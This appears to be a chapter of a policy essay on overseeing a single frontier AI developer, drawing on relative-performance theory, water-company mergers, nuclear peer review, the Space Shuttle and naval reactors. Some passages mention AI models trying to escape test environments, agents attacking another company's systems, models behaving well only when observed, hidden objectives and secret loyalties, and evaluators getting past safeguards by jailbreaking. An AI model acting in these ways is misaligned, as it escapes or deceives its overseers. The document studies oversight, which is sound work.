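Even if a developer keeps honest records and writes a thorough safety case, its overseers have to interpret them. Suppose its models tried to escape from their test environments ten times last year. The developer may have been careless, or the latest generation of models may be unusually hard to control. Ten attempts would look like good work if four other developers with similar models and testing had about 50 each, but like neglect if the others had none.

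### How comparison reveals effort

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed when one agent's results help to judge another's. In a simple version of the problem, firm i's measured result is

$$x_i = e_i + \theta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here e is the firm's effort, which the overseer can't observe; θ is a shock that affects all firms equally; and ε is the firm's own luck. For AI developers, θ could be a new training method that makes everyone's models more deceptive. Suppose θ has a variance of 9, each firm's ε has a variance of 1, and they are all independent.

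An overseer who sees only one firm's result faces a variance of 9 + 1 = 10 from chance alone. If she subtracts a similar firm's result, θ cancels and only the two firms' own luck remains, with a variance of 2. If she subtracts the average result of m other firms, the variance is

$$1 + \frac{1}{m}$$

or 1.25 with four others. The last column of the table assumes that chance follows a normal distribution. It shows how often a firm that made the expected effort would still score at least 2 points too low through bad luck.

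| Number of firms | Variance due to chance | Careful firm scores at least 2 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 4% |

An overseer's job gets somewhat harder when five firms merge into two, and much harder when those two merge, because she then has no other firm for comparison and can't tell whether a bad safety record is due to carelessness or a difficult year.

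These figures depend on the shared shock being large. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, found that paying people by relative performance is better than judging each alone when they face a lot of common uncertainty, and that the results improve with more contestants. If θ had a variance of only 0.5, subtracting one other firm's result would raise the variance from 1.5 to 2, because the other firm's luck would add more variance than removing the shared shock would take away. The overseer would do better to subtract a third of the other firm's result, which would lower the variance to 1.33.

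In this theory, rivalry is useful only for the information it provides. As Holmstrom put it, "Competition per se is worthless". An overseer could therefore do without rivals if she had another source of the same information. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), gives the general rule that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the agent did once the result is known. The signal can reveal part of the luck, as another firm's result does, or measure effort directly, as an inspector tries to do.

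Regulators can also use comparison to set payments. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, started from the observation that a regulated monopoly has little reason to cut its costs, because its regulator will lower its price to match. He proposed making each firm's price depend on the costs of identical firms. In the simplest version, the allowed price is the average cost of the others:

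$$p_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j$$

Suppose a regulator sets each firm's price at the average of the other firms' costs. If three firms have unit costs of 90, 100 and 110, their prices are 105, 100 and 95, and the firm with the highest costs loses 15 per unit. If that firm cuts its costs to 100, its price stays at 95, so it keeps the whole saving. A safety regulator could similarly charge each developer for incidents above the average of the others. But with only one firm, there are no others to average, so the regulator has to use the firm's own past costs or an estimate of what they should be.

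### Water companies as comparators

England and Wales have 16 regional water companies, and households can't choose between them. The regulator, Ofwat, compares the companies when it decides how much each may charge and sets targets for matters such as leaks and interruptions. A merger between two of them leaves Ofwat with one fewer company to compare, although it doesn't reduce customers' choice. Under a special test, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must therefore open an in-depth investigation if a merger is likely to harm Ofwat's ability to make comparisons, unless one of the companies is very small. The CMA can clear such a merger if benefits to customers outweigh the harm, or if the companies offer an adequate remedy.

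In January 2024 Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought the much smaller Sutton and East Surrey Water (SES). The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) shows how hard it is to value a lost comparator. The simplest method, which counts only the loss of one data point, found that Ofwat's cost models would become between 0 and 5 per cent less precise. That range is about what one would expect, because if precision grows with the square root of the number of companies, going from 17 comparators to 16 makes the estimates about 3 per cent less precise.

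A second method simulated the merger and estimated the 24 models again. Pennon's consultants found that the confidence intervals became 5 to 10 per cent narrower on average, but the CMA explained why this apparent gain in precision could be misleading. If two similar companies have very different costs, one may be inefficient, or the model may be missing something important. Merging them averages out the difference, so the model looks more reliable than it is. Ofwat also checked the predictions for each company separately and found that precision got worse in over half of the cases. The CMA gave more weight to the simpler method.

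A merger can also hide how efficient the best companies are. South West Water was efficient and SES was below average, so combining their figures would obscure South West Water's performance. The consultants still calculated that the merger would usually make Ofwat's cost standard tougher. They had set the standard at the upper quartile, which is the fifth most efficient of 17 companies but falls between the fourth and fifth of 16. Ofwat objected that the formula caused this change, since no company had become more efficient.

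The CMA found in May 2024 that Pennon's purchase of SES Water was likely to make it harder for Ofwat to compare water companies. It cleared the merger in June after Pennon agreed to keep reporting separately on SES, which the CMA said would let Ofwat maintain a separate limit on SES's wholesale water prices. According to The Water Report's *CMA clears Pennon’s purchase of SES Water* (2024), the separate data must be independently assured, and Pennon must share half of the savings from the merger with customers.

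Pennon's remedy preserves both businesses' figures, but those figures are no longer independent because one board now decides how much effort each business makes. The CMA also noted that each further merger may do more harm than the one before, because fewer comparators remain. The table above shows an extreme case of the same pattern.

Since 2023, energy networks in Great Britain have had a regime similar to water's, and regulators first used it for a takeover in 2025, according to Oxera's *Water mergers*. Oxera, a consultancy that advised the buyer in that takeover and Pennon in the SES merger, says that mergers can also make the remaining companies easier to compare. A government that wanted to merge its AI developers could apply the same test, asking whether the reduction in race pressure was worth more than the comparisons that overseers would lose.

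Comparing companies with one another hasn't made the English water industry a success. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) describes high numbers of pollution incidents and excessive interruptions to supply. It calls for clear inspection standards and better checks on the data that companies report. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report* recommended a fundamental reset. Comparing sixteen companies can show which is worst, but not whether the best is good enough, and it is of little use if the figures are wrong.

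### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators built a different system, in which engineers from one company examine another company's plant. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the industry set and enforce its own standards of excellence. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

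About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, including its own staff and people on loan from other operators, to spend two weeks at each plant. The team watches control-room crews, maintenance work and training, and reads documents. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the companies at a private meeting, where executives whose plants do badly have to face their peers.

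The ratings also affect what operators pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, covers damage to their plants and losses from long shutdowns. It requires its American members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Because the operators share losses, as they do in the liability pool, they have a reason to want honest ratings of each other.

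Peer pressure was slow to work at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the operating company's board that the company itself needed major changes, and its most senior executives soon left. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, treats the NRC as essential to the institute's influence. Nuclear companies took INPO seriously partly because a regulator that could close plants backed it.

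American plants improved a great deal after 1979. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, and about once a year or less by the mid-1990s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every plant joined, which left no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same years, and operators gained experience. INPO and the NRC both missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that the warning before Three Mile Island had come from. In 2002 workers there found that acid leaking for years had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure.

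A country with only one nuclear operator can still use peer review. EDF belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, and foreign engineers who run similar reactors review its plants. They have no reason to hide what they know, since their companies don't compete with EDF to be first. A single AI developer would have no such peers. If it had a foreign rival, neither would be likely to let the other review its work.

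### What comparison has revealed about AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, but they have sometimes examined each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

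A refusal rate of 70 per cent means little by itself. Compared with the other company's results, it shows that the two developers made different trade-offs between being wrong and being unhelpful. But each company designed its tests around its own models, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair to either.

Government evaluators can run the same test on every developer's models. In a December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that no developer could do better. But the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so even the best result was not reassuring.

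In its July 2025 ranking of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and the other four a D or an F. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. Without letter grades, the ranking would have put one company first in that category without showing that all the plans were poor.

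Comparison can also show a developer where to look for problems. OpenAI's disclosure of an accident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, where it found the three breaches it reported in July. Some of the evidence had been there for three months. This benefit doesn't appear in Holmström's model, where the overseer already knows what to measure. It may matter more than the ranking when a technology is new, because nobody has a complete list of the ways the technology can fail.

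### Replies to the case for comparison

Comparing developers doesn't reveal a flaw they all share. The difference between two firms' results depends on the difference in their safety effort, e₁ − e₂, so it doesn't change if both cut their effort by 2 points. Frontier developers are similar enough that they could all neglect the same danger and each look normal beside the others. Overseers therefore learn less from comparing them than they would from comparing the same number of independent developers. But going from five developers to one wouldn't make a shared flaw any easier to see.

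Another reply is that firms learn to do well in rankings without becoming safer. Holmström's example is the bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to invent customer accounts. An AI developer could publish long policies to improve its grade, or train its models on the type of questions that evaluators ask. INPO's teams are harder to satisfy with paperwork because they watch people work for two weeks. But a single developer could also train its models to pass a fixed test, and it would have no rival with a reason to point this out.

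Rankings can damage cooperation too. Holmström warns that people who work together may help each other less when someone compares them, or may collude to keep standards low. American nuclear operators could share their mistakes freely partly because they sold power in separate territories when they founded INPO. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more to lose by being open. A single developer would avoid this problem with other companies but could still have it among its own teams.

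The strongest reply is probably that good absolute standards don't require comparison with other developers. Holmström describes a case in which one result is enough. Suppose luck can add between 0 and 1 to a firm's effort but never reduce it. If the required effort is 5, a result of 4.9 proves that the firm did less than it should have. Some safety requirements are similar to this case. A developer that failed to keep its agents' logs, or let a model connect to the internet during a test that was supposed to be isolated, can't blame a difficult generation of models.

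English drinking water shows that such standards can work. The law limits the amount of lead, bacteria and many other substances in tap water, and water companies meet the limits in more than 99.9 per cent of tests. The Commons committee says drinking water is one of the few parts of the system that work relatively well. But doctors and chemists can study what a given amount of lead does to people, and nobody has comparable knowledge about most of what worries people about frontier AI. A regulator who wanted to limit how often a model may deceive its users would have to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 without good evidence of what either rate would lead to.

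Regulators often set a limit by looking at what the best companies can achieve. After the UK AI Security Institute's result, a regulator could reasonably demand safeguards that withstand experts for seven hours, because one developer has built them. If there had been only one developer, and it had said that ten minutes was the best anyone could do, a regulator would have had trouble proving it wrong. A single developer could therefore inherit useful standards from the period before the monopoly, but those standards would become outdated as its systems changed.

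### Substitutes for a rival

A good substitute for a rival must face the same difficulties as the developer, make its own decisions, and have results that reach the overseer. No available substitute meets all three conditions.

**Parallel teams.** If a single project had two teams build separate systems, to keep one in reserve, the teams could also report separately, much as Pennon must for SES. (The United States has kept competing nuclear weapons laboratories for a similar reason.) The teams would face the same technical difficulties, so comparing them would remove θ, but it would also remove the effect of their shared leadership. If the project's director halves both teams' budget for safety research, both results fall by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. The overseer would learn which team was more careful, but not whether the project as a whole was careful.

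The director would also find it hard to keep the teams independent. Each team would want to use the other's discoveries, and the director would save money by letting them share. If the director rewarded the better team, each would have a reason to hide its methods from the other.

**Older models.** An overseer can compare a new model with the one before it, and she can run current tests on the old model as long as the developer keeps a copy. If a new test finds twice as much deception in the old model as earlier tests did, the test has improved, and she should allow for that before attributing a higher result to the new model.

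The disadvantage is that newer models may be harder to control, so θ no longer cancels completely. Suppose the change in difficulty from one generation to the next has a variance of 4. The difference between the two results then has a variance of 6, which is lower than 10 but three times the variance when the comparison is with a rival at the same stage. An older model's result also provides little evidence about dangers that appear only in more capable models. And if the developer knows that this year's result will become next year's target, it has a reason not to do too well.

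A foreign developer can serve as a comparison because it makes its own decisions and faces much the same technical problems. If it publishes its models' weights, as several Chinese companies do, overseers can test the models themselves. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests when attacked with a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

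That result made the American companies look careful, but they might have looked less careful beside a better competitor. Foreign comparisons would be even weaker if the other country stopped publishing its best models, which is likely if it regards them as military secrets. The overseer would then have to rely on official claims and intelligence reports. If the proposal for a single developer succeeded worldwide, there would be no foreign developers left to compare it with.

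Outside evaluators and auditors can try to observe the developer's effort directly. In the earlier example, an audit that measured effort with an error variance of 2 would be as informative as one rival. If the developer controlled what the auditors saw and the error variance rose to 20, combining the audit with the developer's own result would still leave a variance of 6.7. Both calculations apply only to random error. If the developer deceives its auditors, the error always favours the developer, and more audits of the same kind will not average it out.

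In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The first level matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. At the second level, auditors get more access to confidential information and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

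Being unable to rule out deception is a problem with any developer, but it matters most when there is only one. With several, an overseer can at least notice when one developer's results differ from the others'. A single developer would need the highest level of audit from the start, because the overseer would have no other developers' results for comparison.

Auditors who visit once also miss later changes. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They want continuous automated monitoring and new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer for months with a desk and a login, could notice changes as they happen. Similarly, the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It normally moves them after at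 most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for dangers that arise before release, such as an experimental model with access to the developer's own computers. But Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to judge companies partly by industry best practice, which a single developer would set for itself. An auditor could establish that the developer had kept its promises, but would find it much harder to judge whether they were good enough.

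### Who would have the skill and independence

People who have built frontier systems are best able to audit a frontier developer. Today an evaluator can hire a researcher who has left OpenAI to examine Anthropic, or the reverse. If there were only one developer, nearly everyone with recent experience would work there, have worked there or hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors. With a single developer, this rule would protect independence but exclude many qualified candidates, and the knowledge of those still eligible would be a year or two old.

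University researchers could fill part of the gap if they had access to the models. An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 suggests how important access is. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed.

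The experiment also suggests a way to judge auditors when there is only one developer. A public body could plant known flaws in copies of the developer's models and have several auditing organisations look for them. Their results would be comparable because they would all face the same task. If one organisation found eight flaws out of ten and another found three, the public body would know which to trust with the real system. The test would measure the auditors' skill but not their honesty, and it would probably overstate that skill somewhat, because people plant flaws they can already imagine.

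Auditors are less honest when the company they examine chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

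A single developer could likewise pay a fee into a fund that somebody else controls. Random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, where an auditor who offended one factory could work for hundreds of others. An auditing organisation that specialised in frontier AI would have only one client and would have to close if it lost access, so the law would have to guarantee that access. Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees accountants in the United States.

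Government inspectors don't depend on fees, but they may depend on the developer in other ways. The FAA let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf, partly because it had too few experts. A state project would create a more direct conflict, since the same government would own the developer and employ its inspectors. The United States had this arrangement in nuclear power until 1975, when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated reactors.

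An international project might do better. Under MacAskill's scheme, each founding country could send its own evaluators, who would answer to different governments and could check each other's findings. Because they would have similar access, a disagreement between them would be informative. But they might all have an interest in the project's success, particularly if their governments received a share of the profits.

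Evaluators also need somebody who will act on what they find. Hadshar and Davidson add in their study for Forethought that a single project, with no rivals to expose malpractice, might more easily install undetected secret loyalties (hidden instructions that make a model serve particular people). Transparency rules can replace some of the rivals' scrutiny, but a project that already has great power can abandon such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. An embedded evaluator who found a secret loyalty would have to report it to the people who had put it there, unless the law gave her someone else to report it to.

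## Three single-operator programmes: the Space Shuttle, US naval reactors and nuclear weapons design

Three American government programmes had much shorter records than airlines and water companies, and far fewer organisations to compare them with, which puts them closer to the position of a single AI developer. NASA was the only organisation that regularly flew anything like the Space Shuttle. One office controls every reactor in the US Navy. The nuclear weapons programme has had two design laboratories since 1952, but only the American armed forces handle the finished weapons.

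### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011. The Soviet Union flew a similar spacecraft, Buran, only once and without a crew, so NASA never had a useful point of comparison. The Shuttle fleet had completed 24 flights when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters.

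The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, described a disagreement within NASA about the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

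Some data supported the higher estimates. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might reduce the failure rate to a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials answered that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

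Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure varied just as much. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, while the managers again said 1 in 100,000. Not all engineers were so cautious. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000.

The success of the first 24 flights was only weak evidence against the engineers' estimate that 1 flight in 100 would be lost. If that estimate was right, there was still a 79 per cent chance that all 24 would succeed. The loss of the 25th was much stronger evidence, because 24 successes followed by a loss are about 790 times as likely at 1 in 100 as at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who had been 99 per cent sure that the managers were right should then have given the engineers' figure a probability of nearly 90 per cent. NASA could have learned much of this earlier from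 the O-rings, because hot gas had eroded them on previous flights.

NASA managers had treated the erosion of the Shuttle's O-rings as reassuring. On one flight a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which one failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint.

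He found that NASA had loosened the rules for the engines' turbine blades in the same way. NASA had started from an aviation rule that allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. It then applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines and stopped requiring the doubled running time. The new limit for one set of blades was 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks after exactly that long. Finally, NASA stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke completely, and treated cracks as a maintenance problem instead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the "normalization of deviance", as Columbia Magazine recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

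### What NASA did not keep

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint, and then completed 87 successful flights in a row. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The run of successes was only weak evidence for this, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of failure on each flight, the chance of 87 successes in a row was 42 per cent.

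In January 2003 a piece of foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The damaged Shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing another seven people. Foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the strikes, like the cracked blades, as a maintenance issue. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers decided the pictures were unnecessary.

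The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident to NASA's culture as much as to the foam. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had asked for a headquarters office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the space flight centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check, and NASA left this unchanged after government auditors criticised it in 1990. In 1999 a team appointed by NASA warned that managers were using past success to justify taking more risk. The board concluded that by 2003 the weak response to unexpected behaviour, the silence of safety staff and the schedule pressure had all returned.

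NASA could feel that pressure without a competitor. The Rogers Commission attributed it partly to the country's reliance on the Shuttle as its main launcher, which pushed NASA to fly more often. NASA did have rivals in 1986, since the Soviet Union was still active in space and Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial satellites. By 2003 the Cold War was over and the Shuttle no longer launched satellites for paying customers. Yet the Shuttle budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade, and managers were trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, a deadline that the board called artificial. Cost and a government deadline were enough to create the pressure, and step 3 of the argument for a single developer does not rule out either as a reason to cut safety work.

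NASA ended the Shuttle programme in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true risk per flight is wide, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 39 per cent if the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated.

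The Shuttle mainly endangered its crew, who had volunteered and whom NASA badly wanted to bring home. According to the Columbia board, no member of the public had ever been injured by an American space flight. Columbia's debris fell mostly on thinly populated country, where the chance that it would seriously injure at least one person was between 9 and 24 per cent. Over a city such as Houston, it would most likely have caused one or two casualties. The board found no record that NASA had tried, before the accident, to assess the risk of re-entry to people on the ground, and the FAA's rules for commercial launches did not apply to a flight that the government controlled.

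A frontier AI developer differs from NASA mainly in that most of the harm from its failures would fall on outsiders. It might also be unable to stop for 32 months, as NASA did with Shuttle flights after Challenger, if hospitals and ministries depended on its models. NASA could measure erosion in the Shuttle's O-rings, whereas an AI model may behave well whenever it is being observed. The Shuttle's main engine is a closer parallel. Engine makers usually test materials and parts separately before assembling them, but NASA designed this engine all at once, so faults were hard to trace and expensive to fix. AI developers also produce a whole system through training and study it afterwards, and they understand its parts even less than NASA understood the engine's.

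### US naval reactors

Naval Reactors, officially the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, should be the most encouraging example for supporters of a single developer. The law makes it responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal of the Navy's reactors, and for choosing and training the people who run them. Contractors do much of the work, but a small headquarters makes all the major technical decisions. The programme's director also holds a post in the Department of Energy.

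The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reported 97 operating reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years by December 2024, without a reactor accident or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The total had passed 7,700 reactor-years by August 2025, according to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS.

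This is an excellent record, but it is compatible with a true accident rate as high as one per 2,600 reactor-years. If naval reactors had severe accidents at the same rate as the world's commercial reactors, about one per 6,700 reactor-years, there would be roughly a one in three chance of having had none to date. The Navy's account does not define an accident, but its claim presumably also covers accidents less severe than Three Mile Island, which would make it more impressive. The case for Naval Reactors therefore rests partly on how the programme operates.

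Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactors programme for more than 33 years, until 1982. Directors are now appointed for at least eight years, although Admiral John Richardson left after about three, in 2015. Directors who stay for eight years or more are often still in charge when the consequences of their decisions appear, which is less common among politicians and company executives. Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join, according to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Trainees spend 24 weeks on theory and another 24 at a training reactor, where they must qualify before they go to sea. They must then qualify again on their own ship.

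Rickover was also conservative about design. In the 1950s the programme developed reactors cooled by pressurised water and by liquid metal, and sent one of each to sea. The liquid-metal reactor worked, but water proved better in practice, and every American nuclear warship since has used it. New designs go through a prototype on land before they enter the fleet. An opinion piece in SpaceDaily argues that Rickover had simply picked a basically sound technology, while NASA was stuck with a poor one. If so, his management explains less of the programme's safety record, although choosing the technology was part of his job.

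The Columbia board presented Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. It was struck by how the programme encouraged dissent. If nobody offered a minority opinion, managers had to look for the weaknesses themselves. Naval Reactors also recorded the reason for every technical requirement, so a later engineer who wanted to relax one could find out why it existed. It had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, and some senior NASA managers attended the 143rd presentation of that course. Most importantly for the board, Naval Reactors separated responsibility for technical requirements from responsibility for cost and schedule, while NASA gave both to the Shuttle's managers.

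### The evidence about naval reactors

Much of this evidence comes from the programme itself, including its claim that its record surpasses that of any other nuclear programme. Outsiders have examined parts of the programme. NASA engineers visited it for *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), and a federal performance review, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, gave it its highest rating. The programme also reports that university studies of submariners and shipyard workers found no cancer risk linked to radiation. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a commercial plant, does not license warships' reactors.

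A good reputation can also reduce scrutiny. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, which includes Naval Reactors, reviewed what it should learn from Columbia, it left Naval Reactors out because of the programme's recognised strong safety record (NNSA, 2004). Ten years later, a sailor reported being offered the answers to a qualification exam, which led the Navy to discover that sailors at its training reactors in South Carolina had been sharing the answers for years. It removed at least 34 sailors. Nobody was harmed, but the programme cites this training as a main reason for its safety.

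The naval reactor programme's record also counts only reactor accidents. The Navy lost the nuclear submarines Thresher in 1963, with 129 people on board, and Scorpion in 1968, with 99. It did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. The leading explanation for Thresher is that a burst pipe caused flooding and an electrical fault, which shut down the reactor, and the crew could not restore power in time to surface. The reactor shut down as designed, which may have contributed to the loss of the ship. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster, and set up a separate programme, SUBSAFE, to certify that hulls and pipes could keep water out.

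The Soviet navy's reactor programme turned out very differently from the US one, although it too was a state monopoly and most of the navy's submarines also used pressurised-water reactors.

- In 1961 a pipe failed in the cooling system of K-19, which had no proper backup. Crew members went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.
- In 1968 the liquid-metal reactor of K-27 overheated, and nine of the crew died.
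- In 1985 workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok accidentally started a chain reaction when they lifted the reactor's lid. The explosion killed ten people.

The Soviet authorities kept these accidents secret for years, so other crews and shipyards could learn little from them. They had also hurried K-19 into service to catch up with the United States. But Rickover hurried too, getting a nuclear submarine to sea in less than seven years, so race pressure alone cannot explain the difference in safety. Neither can the choice of pressurised water. The comparison is mainly a reason not to credit Naval Reactors' safety to its monopoly, since the Soviet navy had one too.

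A naval engineer can spend a career improving one type of reactor whose physics has been well understood since the 1950s, but a frontier AI developer may change its methods several times in a few years. Naval reactors also stay on warships under trained crews, while an AI developer lets millions of untrained people use its product. The crews live a few metres from the reactor, so they share the danger of an accident, which an AI developer's staff might not do to the same degree.

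### Two laboratories for nuclear weapons

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs and was the only American weapons design laboratory until 1952. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was too slow to develop the hydrogen bomb, and he campaigned for a second laboratory after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the idea because it would divide scarce talent. The Atomic Energy Commission eventually agreed to a new laboratory at Livermore, California, which opened in September 1952. Two months later, Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device without Livermore's help.

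The government therefore created Livermore as a competitor to Los Alamos mainly to gain speed, and safety was at most a minor reason. Livermore's early work supports the objection that rivals take chances. Its physicists tried unconventional designs, and their first test, in 1953, produced such a weak explosion that part of the tower holding the device was left standing. They later designed a compact warhead for submarine missiles, which Los Alamos had been less eager to attempt.

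The second laboratory became more useful as a check after the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992. Designers can no longer explode a warhead to test it, so they rely on experiments with its parts and on computer simulations. Every year the laboratories' directors report to the government on the condition of the weapons they are responsible for, and each director must have a separate team of experts challenge the assessment. Since about 2010, Los Alamos and Livermore have also assessed each other's warheads, sharing their data but analysing it independently with their own computer programs. Unlike most overseers of secret work, a Livermore physicist can understand a Los Alamos design in detail without having a career invested in it.

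The two laboratories are not fully independent. The same department pays for both, and for about a decade from 2007 the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel were partners in the companies that ran them. The laboratories share much of their scientific history, so both could hold the same mistaken assumption. They have also had few chances to compete on new designs since the Cold War, which makes it harder for either to keep the skills needed to judge the other's work.

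### Near accidents with nuclear weapons

The laboratories' reviews cover design, but the armed forces, which move, store and guard the weapons, had no equivalent reviewer during the Cold War. They had to ensure that the weapons would always work when the president ordered their use and would never go off otherwise. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Some scattered plutonium near members of the public, as when a bomber broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares in 1966. A nuclear war started by mistake could have killed far more people around the world.

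The political scientist Scott Sagan used this history to test two theories. High reliability theory holds that a well-designed organisation can make up for human error and avoid disasters. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes others. *Book Reviews The Limits of Safety* describes how Sagan applied both to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American early-warning system, a bomber crash in Greenland and the nuclear alert of 1973. The military's good record should have favoured high reliability theory, but the near accidents Sagan uncovered fitted Perrow's theory better.

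Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells a case from the Cuban missile crisis. When the alert began, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a test flight. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads might have mistaken the launch for an attack.

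The Greenland case shows how an extra safeguard can create a new danger. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, where the United States had an early-warning radar. Bombers patrolled there partly so that, if the radar went silent, a crew could check whether the base still existed. If a bomb had exploded in the crash, the bomber and the radar would have gone silent together, just as they would in a Soviet attack. *Limits of safety*, an abstract from Stanford University, lists such hidden common failures as one of three limits on the safety of organisations that manage nuclear weapons. The other two are tight coupling and people's own interests, which get in the way of learning from accidents.

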